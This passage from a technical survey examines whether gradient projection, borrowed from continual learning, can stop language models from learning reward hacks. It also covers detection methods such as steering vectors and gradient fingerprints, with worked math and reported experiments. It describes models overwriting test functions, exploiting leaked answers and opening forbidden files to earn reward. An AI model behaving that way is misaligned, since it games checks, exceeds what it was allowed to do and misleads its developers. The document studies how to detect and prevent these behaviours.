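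*Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses no stored data. It computes the SVD of the current weight matrix and confines a low-rank update to the directions where the weights are weakest, on the assumption that these hold little earlier knowledge. This suits a developer who has a model's weights but not its training data. However, the reasoning that made null-space methods exact no longer applies, because a direction to which the layer barely responds may still be present in its inputs. In that case $\Delta W x$ isn't zero and the output changes.

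### Cost and accuracy side by side

Saha and colleagues ran most of these methods on the same problem, training a network with about 100,000 weights on ten shuffled versions of the digit task in sequence. They included replay, which mixes stored examples from old tasks into the new training.

| Method | What it stores | Final average accuracy | Backward transfer (points) | Training time (seconds) |
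|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGD | Output gradients for the whole network | 82.6% | −14 | 1,658 |
| GEM | Examples | 83.4% | −15 | 1,639 |
| A-GEM | Examples | 83.6% | −14 | 445 |
| Replay | Examples | 87.2% | −11 | 259 |
| OWM | One projector per layer | 90.7% | −1 | 396 |
| GPM | Leading input directions per layer | 93.9% | −3 | 245 |

Training on all ten tasks together reached 96.7%. GPM also used about 400 times less memory than OGD. GPM's developers ran the comparison on a very small network, so the exact ranking is somewhat uncertain. But the gap between the layer-by-layer methods and the rest is large and fits the theory. OWM and GPM protect a layer's outputs for steps of any size, while OGD, GEM and A-GEM rely on small steps.

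Replay did better than OGD, GEM and A-GEM, and took less time than any of them. GEM, A-GEM and replay had equal memory for old examples, and training on those examples worked better than using them as constraints. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, replay nearly matched GPM, with 71.7% accuracy against 72.5%. In class-incremental learning, Saha and colleagues found that an older method that replays data did better than GPM, and they suggested combining GPM with a small amount of replay.

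## What do the methods guarantee?

The proven guarantees for projection methods concern preserving old tasks or balancing several wanted ones. Most hold only while the steps are small or the gradients barely change. Applying these guarantees to blocking a behavior requires adapting them, which adds further conditions.

### Small steps and stored gradients

Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) relies on a straight-line approximation. If the weights $w$ change by a small amount $\Delta w$, the output on a stored example $x$ changes by

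$$f(x; w + \Delta w) - f(x; w) = \nabla f(x; w) \cdot \Delta w + \text{terms of order } \lVert \Delta w \rVert^2$$

OGD makes the first term zero, and the remaining error shrinks with the square of the step size. Farajtabar and colleagues also prove that a small enough projected step still lowers the new task's loss, unless the projection removes the whole gradient. The part of the gradient $g$ that the projection removes is perpendicular to the part $\tilde g$ that it keeps, so $g \cdot \tilde g = \lVert \tilde g \rVert^2$, which is positive whenever $\tilde g$ is nonzero.

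The approximation holds near the weights where the stored gradients were computed, but OGD keeps using those gradients throughout the new task. Farajtabar and colleagues justify this by arguing that a large network has weights close to the old solution that solve both tasks, and that the stored gradients are still about right there. They also found that large learning rates made OGD perform worse.

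The protection can fail even when every step is perpendicular to the stored gradient. Suppose the output is the product of two weights, $f = w_1 w_2$, and the old task ended at $(1, 1)$, where the gradient of the output is also $(1, 1)$. Let the new task's gradient be $(3, 1)$ throughout, so that OGD always projects it to $(1, -1)$. One projected step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights to $(0.9, 1.1)$ and lowers the output from 1 to 0.99, whereas an ordinary step would have lowered it to 0.63. After ten projected steps, however, the weights are $(0, 2)$ and the output is 0. A hundred steps with a learning rate of 0.01 end at the same point. If the trainer had recomputed the output's gradient before each of the hundred steps, the output would have stayed above 0.99.

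### Very wide networks

Stored gradients would stay accurate if the network's output were a linear function of its weights. Extremely wide networks come close to this, because each weight moves so little during training that the output gradients stay almost constant. Theorists call this the neural tangent kernel regime, where the kernel is the table of dot products between those gradients.

Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, proved that in this regime, if an old example's gradient is in memory, OGD keeps the network's output on that example exactly the same through any number of later tasks. Each later step is perpendicular to the stored gradient, so the sum of those steps is too. Because the gradient is constant, the change in output is the dot product of the gradient with that sum, which is zero.

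To protect a whole training set this way, the trainer must store a gradient for every example. For data outside the memory, Bennani and colleagues prove only an upper bound on the expected error. The bound for ordinary training has a forgetting term that OGD's bound lacks, but both bounds grow as the tasks become less alike. *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (2020) extends Bennani and colleagues' formula for the weight changes to a memory that keeps only some of the directions.

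Bennani and colleagues then tested where the regime stops holding. They compared OGD with a variant, OGD+, that keeps some old examples and recomputes their gradients after each task. Recomputing cut average forgetting from 17.8 to 8.6 percentage points on rotated digits, where the network had only about two weights per training example, and from 9.7 to 6.0 points on shuffled digits. Recomputing made no real difference on CIFAR-100, with 28 weights per example, or on a set of bird photographs, with 1,166. They conclude that the gradients change much less in networks with many weights per example.

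Even so, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by about 21 and 13 points in the two larger networks. This is probably because the theorem covers only stored examples, while the researchers measured accuracy on whole tasks. Out-of-date gradients are a less likely cause, since recomputing them didn't help. A language model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples has far more weights per example than any of these networks, but that doesn't prove its gradients stay constant.

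### Tasks that share a solution

Keeping old outputs fixed is of little use if the network can't learn the new task. Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, study whether it can by imagining a learner that solves each new task using only weights that solve every earlier task perfectly. They show that in linear regression, OGD amounts to gradient descent on this restricted problem. If OGD starts from a perfect solution to the old tasks, it converges to the best solution of the new task that keeps the old ones solved. Peng and Vidal (2025), in *Mathematics of Continual Learning*, add that in this setting gradient projection, the ideal learner and a related method from signal processing all reach the same solution, the one with the smallest weights.

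These results assume that some setting of the weights solves all the tasks at once. Suppose the old task requires $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ and the weights are at $(1, 1)$. Projection then allows movement only along $(1, -1)$. If the new task requires $w_1 = 2$, training reaches $(2, 0)$, which solves both tasks. If the new task requires $w_1 + w_2 = 4$, no weights solve both. The new gradient is parallel to $(1, 1)$, so the projection removes all of it and the weights never move.

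Peng and colleagues treat this as a failure, in which the learner is "obsessed with the past", but it could be the right result when the goal is to block unwanted behavior. If a model can earn more reward on a problem only by cheating, the developer would prefer that it learn nothing from that problem.

### GEM and PCGrad

GEM starts from the requirement that training on a new task not raise the loss on any old task's stored examples above its value just before that training began. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato replace this with a condition checked at each step, $\tilde g \cdot g_k \ge 0$ for every old task $k$. The replacement assumes that the loss is nearly linear over one step and that the stored examples represent the old task well.

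GEM recomputes $g_k$ at every step, so it avoids the failure in the product example. Small errors from curvature can still add up, because the condition on each step does not depend on earlier increases. If the old loss has already risen by 0.5, GEM only requires that the next step not raise it further, to first order.

For PCGrad, Yu and colleagues prove convergence with two tasks. They assume that both losses are convex, or bowl-shaped, and that the gradient of their sum changes at a limited rate. If the step size $t$ is small enough, each step taken when the gradients conflict lowers the total loss by at least

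$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, t\, (1 - \cos^2 \phi)\, \lVert g_1 + g_2 \rVert^2$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients. This amount is zero only if the two gradients cancel, which happens at the minimum of the total loss, or if they point in exactly opposite directions, where $\cos \phi = -1$. Training therefore converges to one of these two kinds of point.

With gradients of $(2, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, for example, an ordinary gradient descent step on the total loss would still lower it, but PCGrad removes both gradients and stops. Progress can also be slow near such a point, because the factor in parentheses is only 0.02 at a cosine of −0.99. Yu and colleagues argue that the randomness of training batches makes exact opposition unlikely, and they didn't observe this slowdown in their experiments. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* restates the theorem as convergence to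 a Pareto-stationary point, where no small step improves both tasks at once.

Yu and colleagues also show that, without convexity, PCGrad ends either where the gradients point in opposite directions or where the total loss is almost flat. They extend the theorem to more than two tasks by assuming that the combined step stays within 60 degrees of the plain sum of the gradients. Their proof for that case also relies on the combined step being no longer than the plain sum, which isn't always true. In the earlier two-weight example, PCGrad turned a sum of $(2, 2)$ into the longer vector $(1.6, 3.2)$.

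If a developer pairs the training reward with a loss on honest solutions and the two gradients come to oppose each other exactly, any small step that raises the reward makes the honest solutions less likely. The developer might want training to stop there, in which case the random variation that keeps PCGrad moving would be a drawback.

### Exact protection for linear layers

The null-space guarantee holds for steps of any size, because each linear layer's output on the stored inputs stays exactly the same. Peng and colleagues assume in their version of the layer-by-layer proof that the stored inputs to each layer do not span the layer's whole input space.

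That assumption can fail quickly in a language model. Each token in a transcript gives a layer one input vector, so 13 transcripts of 1,000 tokens give it 13,000 vectors. That is enough to span the whole input space of a GPT-3 layer with 12,288 inputs, so only approximate protection is possible.

The guarantee also covers only the stored inputs. A reworded prompt produces different activations and is protected only as far as those activations lie in the same subspace. The projection can also stop a layer from learning from the fine-tuning data. Saha and colleagues showed that a layer's gradient lies in the span of its inputs, so if the fine-tuning data produce activations inside the protected subspace, the projection removes the layer's entire gradient.

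### From preserving to blocking

To block a behavior, let $u$ be the gradient of the log-probability of the unwanted answers, averaged over a probe set. Let $d$ be the weight change that the optimizer proposes. A small step changes the average log-probability by about $u \cdot d$. The developer wants to prevent increases and allow decreases, so the rule is

$$d' = d - \frac{\max(0,\; u \cdot d)}{u \cdot u}\, u$$

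The vector $u$ is the negative gradient of the supervised loss on the same answers, and $d$ is a weight change, which points against the gradient. The two sign changes cancel, so this is again the one-sided blocking rule.

Suppose $u = (1, 2)$ and the optimizer proposes $d = (0.03, 0.01)$. Then $u \cdot d = 0.05$, so the step would multiply the probability of a single unwanted answer by about 1.05, for example from 2% to 2.1%. The rule changes the step to $(0.02, -0.01)$, whose dot product with $u$ is zero.

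Now suppose the optimizer proposes $(0.01, -0.03)$. Here $u \cdot d = -0.05$, so the step would make the behavior less likely, and the one-sided rule leaves it unchanged. A two-sided rule would change it to $(0.02, -0.01)$ as well, cancelling the improvement. After 50 steps of each kind with $u$ constant, the two-sided rule would leave the probability at 2%, while the one-sided rule would lower it to about 0.16%. This one-way movement can also do harm, because it weakens any useful behavior that depends on the same direction.

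If the step is small enough and $u$ is up to date, the rule guarantees that, to first order, the average log-probability of the probe answers does not rise. This first-order protection probably matters more for blocking unwanted behavior than for preserving old tasks. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) finds that alignment with old-task gradients causes negligible forgetting even when nothing prevents the alignment, so preventing it isn't the main contribution of projection methods. When training on a task ends, the gradient of its loss is usually close to zero, so such a constraint has little effect.

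The gradient of a rare behavior's log-probability need not be small. If a model chooses an answer with probability $p$, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to that answer's logit is $1 - p$, which is 0.99 when $p$ is 1% and 0.01 when $p$ is 99%. Blocking therefore has the strongest gradient signal to use when the unwanted behavior is still rare.

### Five conditions for blocking

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, derive an exact formula for how much an old task's loss changes over a run of constrained steps. The same algebra applies to the log-probability of an unwanted behavior. Let $h_t$ be the stored probe gradient in use at step $t$, $u_t$ the probe gradient at the current weights, and $b_t$ the current gradient for the behavior the developer actually cares about. If $d_t$ is the weight change the optimizer really makes, the total change in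 log-probability is

$$\sum_t \big[\, h_t \cdot d_t \;+\; (b_t - u_t) \cdot d_t \;+\; (u_t - h_t) \cdot d_t \;+\; r_t \,\big]$$

The remainder $r_t$ comes from curvature within the step. Projection controls only $h_t \cdot d_t$, and the other three terms can have either sign. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues confirmed that all 8,192 updates met the constraint, yet one of the two models lost about 96% of its previously correct answers. The first three conditions below follow directly from the formula. The other two concern whether training still works and whether the developer has blocked the right thing.

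1. **The probes cover the behavior.** If the probe gradient differs from the gradient of the behavior in general, the term $(b_t - u_t) \cdot d_t$ can grow while every probe looks safe. Probes that show a model overwriting a test function in short Python programs may not cover the same trick in a large software project. The developer can check this before training, by measuring whether a step that raises the probability of the probe answers also raises that of examples held out from the probe set.

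2. **The directions stay valid.** The last two terms of the formula depend on how far the weights travel between updates of the stored gradient. Suppose the probes represent the behavior perfectly and the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. If the trainer refreshes it every $r$ steps, Ma and colleagues show that the total rise is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta r \sum_t \lVert d_t \rVert^2$. In the product example, a hundred steps without a refresh give a limit of 1, and the output did fall by 1. A refresh before every step lowers the limit to 0.01. LoRA provides an extreme case. Its matrix $B$ starts at zero, which makes the gradient for the other matrix, $A$, zero as well, so a direction stored at the start gives no protection along the weights in $A$.

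3. **The optimizer applies the projected step.** The formula concerns the weight change that actually happens, but many trainers project the gradient and then pass it to Adam, which rescales each entry and mixes in earlier gradients. If that rescaling doubled the first entry of the safe step $(0.02, -0.01)$, the result would be $(0.04, -0.01)$. Its dot product with $u$ is 0.02, so the behavior would become more likely again. In theory the projection should therefore come last, though Ma and colleagues found better retention when they projected before Adam.

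4. **Enough free directions remain.** For a plain gradient step, progress on the training objective is proportional to the squared length of what survives the projection. Changing $(0.03, 0.01)$ to $(0.02, -0.01)$ keeps half of it. If the intended skill needs the same directions as the exploit, blocking one also blocks the other, and each further protected direction can only reduce the room for learning.

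5. **The behavior cannot be reached by another route.** Suppose the probe set includes two exploits, one with a probability of 2% and the other of 0.1%. If training lowers the first log-probability by 5 and raises the second by 5, their average stays the same and the constraint allows it. The first exploit almost disappears, but the second rises to about 15%. A separate constraint for each exploit would prevent this, but only for exploits the developer already knows. Unlike the coverage of the probes, this condition is hard to check in advance, because it depends on what the model discovers during training.

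### A flawed reward keeps pushing

In continual learning, any damage to an old task is usually a side effect of learning the new one. Misreading earlier digits, for example, doesn't help a network learn to read digits with shuffled pixels. In reward hacking, however, a flawed reward function rewards the exploit whenever it works. A successful exploit with a positive advantage $A$ contributes $A$ times the gradient of its log-probability to the update. That contribution pushes the model toward more of the same exploit, so the projection has to repeatedly remove a push in the same direction.

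This makes small errors much more serious. Suppose an imperfect projection lets the exploit's log-probability change by 0.001 at each of 10,000 steps. If the changes are equally likely to be increases or decreases, they typically add up to about 0.1, which changes the probability by roughly 10%. If they are all increases, they add up to 10, which multiplies the odds of the exploit by about 22,000. A behavior that began at one in 100,000 would then appear in about 18% of answers. Imperfect blocking may therefore only postpone reward hacking, and Deng and colleagues describe the effect of their projection as a delay.

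The reward also reinforces exploits that the developer didn't anticipate. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that reward penalties prevented the hacks that a monitor detected, but the model still learned the undetected ones. A projection built from known hacks is likely to have the same problem, because it also leaves the reward for other hacks in place.

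The developer has two advantages. The model has to produce an exploit before the reward can reinforce it, so reinforcement is weak while the exploit is rare, and a projection that works from the first step has much less reinforcement to counter than one added later. The developer can also keep the probe set and recompute $u$ at every step, whereas many continual learning methods are designed for settings where the old data is unavailable.

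Emergent misalignment probably lies between these two cases. A model fine-tuned on bad car-maintenance advice doesn't lower its training loss by also recommending bank robbery, so the broad misalignment is a side effect, as in ordinary forgetting. But if becoming generally malicious is the easiest way for the model to fit the bad advice, training will also push it toward general malice, even though the examples are only about car maintenance.

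## Can an unwanted behavior be captured as gradient directions?

The blocking rule requires a vector $u$, the gradient of the log-probability of the unwanted answers. In continual learning, such vectors can be computed from the old tasks, but a developer worried about reward hacking may have no examples of the exploit the model will find. The developer then needs substitute examples similar enough to the exploit to produce the same gradient.

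### Estimating a direction

The cheapest stand-in is a set of contrasting pairs. For each prompt $x_i$, someone writes a hacked answer $y_i^+$ and a clean answer $y_i^-$, or has the model generate both. The developer then averages the difference between their gradients:

$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_i^+|x_i) - \nabla \log \pi(y_i^-|x_i)\big]$$

The subtraction removes what the two gradients share, such as a large component for writing Python when both answers are Python programs. In a two-weight model, suppose the hacked answer's gradient is $(4, 2)$ and the clean answer's is $(4, -1)$, so the difference is $(0, 3)$. A proposed weight change of $(0.01, 0)$ makes both answers more likely by the same factor. Blocking along the hacked gradient turns this change into $(0.002, -0.004)$, which keeps only 30% of the clean answer's improvement. Blocking along the difference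 doesn't alter the change, but it gives a weaker guarantee, because hacked answers can become more likely as long as clean ones gain at least as much.

Most researchers take the difference between activations instead, which takes less compute because it needs no gradients. They usually use the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. The average difference is called a steering vector because adding it to the activations during generation pushes the model toward the behavior. A steering vector doesn't by itself specify which weight changes to forbid. One option is to replace a layer's weight change $\Delta W$ with $(I - vv^\top)\Delta W$, where $v$ is the steering vector scaled to length one, so that training can't alter how much the layer adds along $v$.

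A developer who already has transcripts of a model cheating can use them to find a direction for that behavior. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, started from 103 transcripts of Qwen3.5-27B working on programming tasks with deliberately broken tests. The model hacked successfully in 42 of them. A second language model marked the passages where Qwen hacked and those where it explicitly declined to. The directions for hacking and declining had a cosine of 0.35, so they partly point the same way. Meek and colleagues suggest that the shared part reflects pressure to finish the task. Blocking the raw hacking direction might therefore also interfere with a model that is about to admit failure. They removed the shared part by subtracting one direction from the other.

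### Steering vectors and an unrelated placebo

One researcher used a single graphics card to test whether steering vectors could sort hacked answers from clean ones. The sorting was meant to guide gradient routing, which sends the gradients of chosen examples to a removable part of the model. The experiment used the environment described earlier, in which Qwen3-4B can overwrite the function that contains the tests.

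To save time, the researcher added about four ready-made hacks to each batch of 32 answers for the first 30 steps. Routing guided by a hack-minus-clean vector then brought the deployed model's hacking rate on held-out problems to zero, compared with 32.3% after ordinary training. But a vector contrasting vampires with werewolves also brought it to zero, and a random direction brought it down to 9.4%. The ready-made hacks came from outside the model, while the honest attempts were its own, so a vector only had to separate inserted text from the model's own writing. Almost any meaningful direction could do that.

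The researcher then removed the inserted hacks and saved the first checkpoint that had produced both a hack and a correct solution. Each direction got an F0.5 score on held-out answers. This score combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are hacks) with recall (the share of hacks that are flagged), gives precision more weight, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Where the direction comes from | True labels | Model-generated pairs | Hand-written pairs | Vampire placebo |
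|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight gradients | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Residual stream | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Inside the LoRA adapter | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Output of the LoRA adapter | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Weight gradients are closest to what a projection would use. With them, the hand-written pairs did worse than the placebo, and the model-generated pairs beat it by only 0.07. Even a direction fitted to the true labels reached only 0.57, so better examples alone would not have solved the problem. The two adapter rows are harder to trust because the model-generated pairs beat the true labels in both, which suggests a lot of noise.

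A direction that classifies poorly might still be useful for projection, because routing has to sort answers one at a time, while projection acts on the average gradient of a batch. If the parts of each gradient unrelated to hacking vary independently, averaging 256 answers shrinks them by a factor of 16, which could make a weak hacking signal clear. The experiment did not test this.

The pairs were somewhat more useful for setting the starting weights. The researcher gave the model two LoRA adapters, started one along the hacking direction and the other along its opposite, and trained both without sorting any answers. With both adapters active, the model hacked in 52.9% of answers. Resetting the hack-seeded adapter to its starting values lowered this to 19.5%, and the model solved 17.2% of the problems honestly. With the signs reversed, the same procedure produced a model that hacked in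 22% of answers and solved 15% of the problems. The difference between the two runs is small for an evaluation on 32 prompts, so much of the drop in hacking may have come from discarding one adapter's training, regardless of the direction's sign.

### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, found a much stronger signal in gradients. Their method, GRIFT, works in four steps:

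1. It selects the five layers that change the model's activations most and attaches LoRA adapters to them.
2. For each answer, it computes the gradient of the supervised loss with respect to those adapters.
3. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed random matrix, which compresses it to 1,024 numbers, and scales the result to length one. This roughly preserves the angles between gradients, so similar gradients get similar fingerprints.
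4. A clustering algorithm splits the fingerprints into two groups. A strong language model reads the 16 answers nearest each group's center and decides which group is hacking.

The tests used small Qwen models at several points during reinforcement learning. In mathematics and programming, the prompts contained disguised hints, such as the correct answer presented as a problem ID. In multiple-choice logic puzzles, the model could earn reward by guessing. On programming and logic, GRIFT reached an F1 score (which weighs precision and recall equally) of about 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the better of two other methods. On mathematics, GRIFT scored 0.77 early in training, while clustering the activations of the same layers scored 0.65, so the gradients contained information that this use of activations missed. GRIFT's score fell to 0.16 by step 20, when about 92% of answers were hacks,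 because the clustering algorithm favors groups of similar size.

Wang and colleagues used GRIFT to choose training data rather than to project gradients. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking took over, sampled answers that earned the reward, discarded those that looked like hacks, and fine-tuned on the rest. In mathematics, honest accuracy rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% after fine-tuning on a random selection of answers and 48.4% after training without the leaked hints. In programming, GRIFT raised honest accuracy from 19.6% to 23.3%, while random selection lowered it to 15.9%.

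Turning these groups into a protected subspace would be harder. The 1,024 numbers don't determine the original gradient, so the developer would have to go back to the full gradients of the answers in the hacking group. Early in the mathematics runs, about a third of that group's answers were honest, meaning they stayed correct when the researchers replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one. A subspace built from the whole group would therefore also block some honest learning.

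### The shortcut direction

A useful direction can also come from sentences unrelated to programming. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) wrote 80 pairs of sentences about taking shortcuts. In one pair, the first sentence describes a plan to close support tickets without fixing anything, because the metric counts closures, and the second describes a plan to fix the underlying problem. They computed a steering vector from 60 pairs and used the other 20 to check it.

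They then trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on programming problems where the models could edit the test function. The vector separated hacks from other answers with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen non-hack, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Control directions for wordiness, formality and code style had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.57.

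This AUC conflicts with the low F0.5 scores above less than it appears to. Suppose 5% of answers are hacks, and a detector catches 85% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the other answers, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.97 implies if the scores follow bell curves. More than half of the flagged answers would not be hacks, and F0.5 would be about 0.52. Hacks are rare early in training, when blocking would be most useful, so false alarms can easily outnumber them.

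Wu and Tang used the vector to change rewards. Within each group of answers to a prompt, they standardized the shortcut scores to get a value $z$ for each answer. If $z$ was positive, they changed the reward $r$ before computing advantages:

$$r' = r\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at $z = 0$ toward 1. With their setting of $\alpha = 2$, the formula makes every affected positive reward negative, although they describe it as a discount. For example, a successful hack with a reward of 3.5 and $z = 1$ gets about −1.6. With $\alpha = 1$, the same hack would keep about 0.9, and Phi still hacked 84.0% of the time in their runs at that setting.

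The paper describes reading the activations at the last token of the prompt. All the answers in a group share the same prompt, so every $z$ would be zero and the penalty would do nothing. The results make sense only if the scores came from the answers themselves.

With $\alpha = 2$, the hack rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9% for Phi and from 78.9% to 15.1% for Llama. A penalty based on another language model's judgment was slightly less effective, with rates of 31.6% and 23.6%. Projecting the shortcut direction out of the activations while the models generated their training answers was much less effective, with rates of 72.3% and 53.4%. The reward change also worked on two newer models, lowering hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% for Qwen3-8B. Phi's honest accuracy rose from 1.2% to 12.0%, close to the 15.2% it reached when trained without the loophole.

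### Known and new exploits

GRIFT can uncover an exploit the developer doesn't know about, because the language model that labels the groups isn't told what the loophole is. But the exploit has to appear often enough to form a group, so GRIFT can detect it only after the model being fine-tuned has begun using it.

The shortcut direction could in principle catch an exploit the first time it appears, because the sentences used to derive it don't describe any coding hack. The evidence for this is limited. Wu and Tang tested only one exploit, and chose the shortcut direction over directions for deception and awareness of being evaluated because it tracked that exploit best.

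Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence of transfer in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on number puzzles, with the target number stored in a file that the model was told not to open. They estimated one direction from synthetic examples of hacked and correct solutions to ordinary software tasks, and another from the model's own permitted and forbidden file accesses. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and a penalty based on a random direction made no difference. Every variant with an estimated direction nearly eliminated the behavior, and the rate of honest solutions reached 96% to 98%. In chess puzzles, the trained models also opened a forbidden solution file in at most 0.4% of attempts, compared with 30% before training.

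Transfer between less similar exploits is weaker. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained detectors on one kind of hack and tested them on others. The AUC was 0.75 to 0.77 between flattering the user and padding answers, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when either the training or the test involved gaming code. A detector trained on flattery would therefore give a developer little warning about rewritten tests.

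### Gradients from insecure and educational code

To prevent emergent misalignment, developers would like to separate the harmful lesson in a dataset from its subject matter. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) comes close to this by comparing 400 examples of insecure code from the dataset that Betley and colleagues used to cause misalignment with 400 examples from an educational version. The answers in the two sets are identical, but in the educational version the user asks for the vulnerabilities for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner. Training on the educational version does not cause broad misalignment.

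For each example, Giordani computed the gradient for one attention layer near the output of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a vector of about 26 million numbers. Gradients from the same set tended to point in similar directions, while gradients from different sets were often orthogonal or negatively correlated. He interprets this to mean that the two framings push the model in opposing directions, even though the code is the same.

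Giordani subtracted the overall mean before comparing gradients, which exaggerates that opposition. Suppose the two sets have average gradients of $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, which point almost the same way, with a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their mean leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, with a cosine of −1. Giordani's result shows that the gradients differ consistently between the sets, but the actual training steps could still be nearly parallel.

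The educational prompts also share stock phrases, so part of the difference may reflect wording. Giordani calls the evidence circumstantial and says structural differences between the datasets could explain it. The difference between the average gradients is still a sensible candidate for a direction to block, because subtracting one average from the other cancels much of what the model learns about the code itself. Giordani did not test whether projecting out this direction prevents misalignment.

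### From detecting a hack to blocking every way of learning it

A detector needs only one reliable difference between hacked and honest answers, but a projection has to cover every direction in which a weight change could make the hack more likely. A direction that works well for detection can therefore do little to block the hack. Suppose the gradient of every hack has a cosine of 0.3 with a direction $v$, while the cosines for honest answers stay within 0.05 of zero. Then $v$ is enough to identify every hack, but projecting it out of a hack's gradient removes only $0.3^2$, or 9%, of the gradient's squared length. To first order, the model would still learn the hack at 91% of the original speed.

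Evidence from activations suggests that capturing a behavior completely can take many directions. In small models, *Refit the Probe* (2026) removed directions one after another until a new linear classifier could no longer detect a simple feature, such as whether a count was odd or even. This took about 140 directions on average in one case. In two others it took nearly all of the 256 directions allowed, a third of the layer's 768 dimensions. In a test on emergent misalignment, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) projected a subspace associated with a misaligned persona out of the weight gradients, and the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 26.7% to 26.6%.

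Training can also create new directions after the developer has chosen which ones to block. Fel and colleagues analyze a two-layer linear model in which a fixed projection $P$ removes the activations that encode an unwanted feature $x_\bullet$. Let $W_\bullet$ be the weights that encode the feature, $w$ the output weights, and $\delta$ the error signal on each example. During training, $W_\bullet$ changes at the rate

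$$\dot W_\bullet = -(Pw)\;\mathbb{E}[\delta\, x_\bullet]$$

The average on the right is not zero as long as the feature would help reduce the error. The model therefore encodes the feature again in the space that the projection leaves open, along a direction the output already uses. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, use the same tendency to make refusals more robust. They remove the directions a language model uses to refuse harmful requests, retrain it to refuse without them, and repeat, so that the model learns several independent ways to refuse. Both results concern projections of activations, but they suggest that training with a reward that keeps favoring a hack could rebuild the hack in a similar way.

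Reinforcement learning may be able to change a model's behavior using very few dimensions. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with about eight billion weights to 91% accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems by adjusting only 13 numbers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that each number scales a fixed random matrix within a small adapter, so the researchers did not choose those directions for mathematics. Nobody has shown that a model can learn a reward hack in so few dimensions. If it can, blocking 1,000 directions in an adapter with three million weights would leave a great many other ways to learn the hack.

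This difference helps explain why the successes above used directions to score answers. When a detector flags a hack and makes the hack's advantage negative, training pushes against its whole gradient, including the 91% that would remain after removing the component along $v$. An incomplete direction can be enough for this, provided it still detects the new hacks the model develops during training.

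## Does the protection last as the weights move?

A developer computes a protected direction at one setting of the weights, and training then changes the weights. Even a direction that captured the unwanted behavior perfectly at the start can fail later, for two reasons. First, the behavior's gradient at the new weights points in a different direction from the stored one. Second, each training step has a finite length, so on a curved loss, a step at exactly a right angle to the gradient can still raise the loss. Recomputing the direction before every step fixes the first problem but not the second.

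### The four parts of a change in loss

Ma and colleagues' exact formula, introduced earlier for an unwanted behavior, separates these errors and applies equally to the loss on an old behavior that the developer wants to keep. It splits the effect of each weight change $d_t$ into four parts: the cached constraint (the dot product of $d_t$ with the stored probe gradient), probe mismatch (the probes differ from the behavior as a whole), staleness (the probe gradient has changed since the trainer stored it) and a remainder from curvature. The projection controls only the cached constraint. For a quadratic loss, the remainder is $\tfrac{1}{2} d_t^\top H d_t$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives.

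The limit given earlier, for gradients that change by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance and a refresh every $r$ steps, assumed perfect probes. If the probe gradient can differ from the behavior's own gradient by up to $D$, the total rise in the old loss is at most

$$D \sum_t \lVert d_t \rVert \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\beta \sum_t \lVert d_t \rVert^2 \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\beta (r-1) \sum_t \lVert d_t \rVert^2$$

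The three parts come from mismatch, curvature and staleness. The staleness part is zero with a refresh every step, but seven times the curvature part with a refresh every eight steps.

A lower learning rate doesn't help much by itself. If training covers a distance $S$ in equal steps and computes the probe gradient $K$ times, the curvature and staleness parts of the limit add up to $\beta S^2 / 2K$, however many steps there are. To lower the limit, the trainer has to recompute the probe gradient more often or move the weights a shorter distance. Since $\beta$ is unknown for large language models, the limit is useful for comparing schedules but not for certifying one.

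### A satisfied constraint and a growing loss

Ma and colleagues also constructed a case that reaches this limit exactly. Suppose the old loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, so its gradient equals the weights, and the probes represent this loss perfectly. Training starts at $(1, 0)$, where the trainer stores the gradient $(1, 0)$. The optimizer repeatedly computes an update such as $(0.05, 0.1)$, and the projection reduces it to $(0, 0.1)$, which is orthogonal to the stored gradient.

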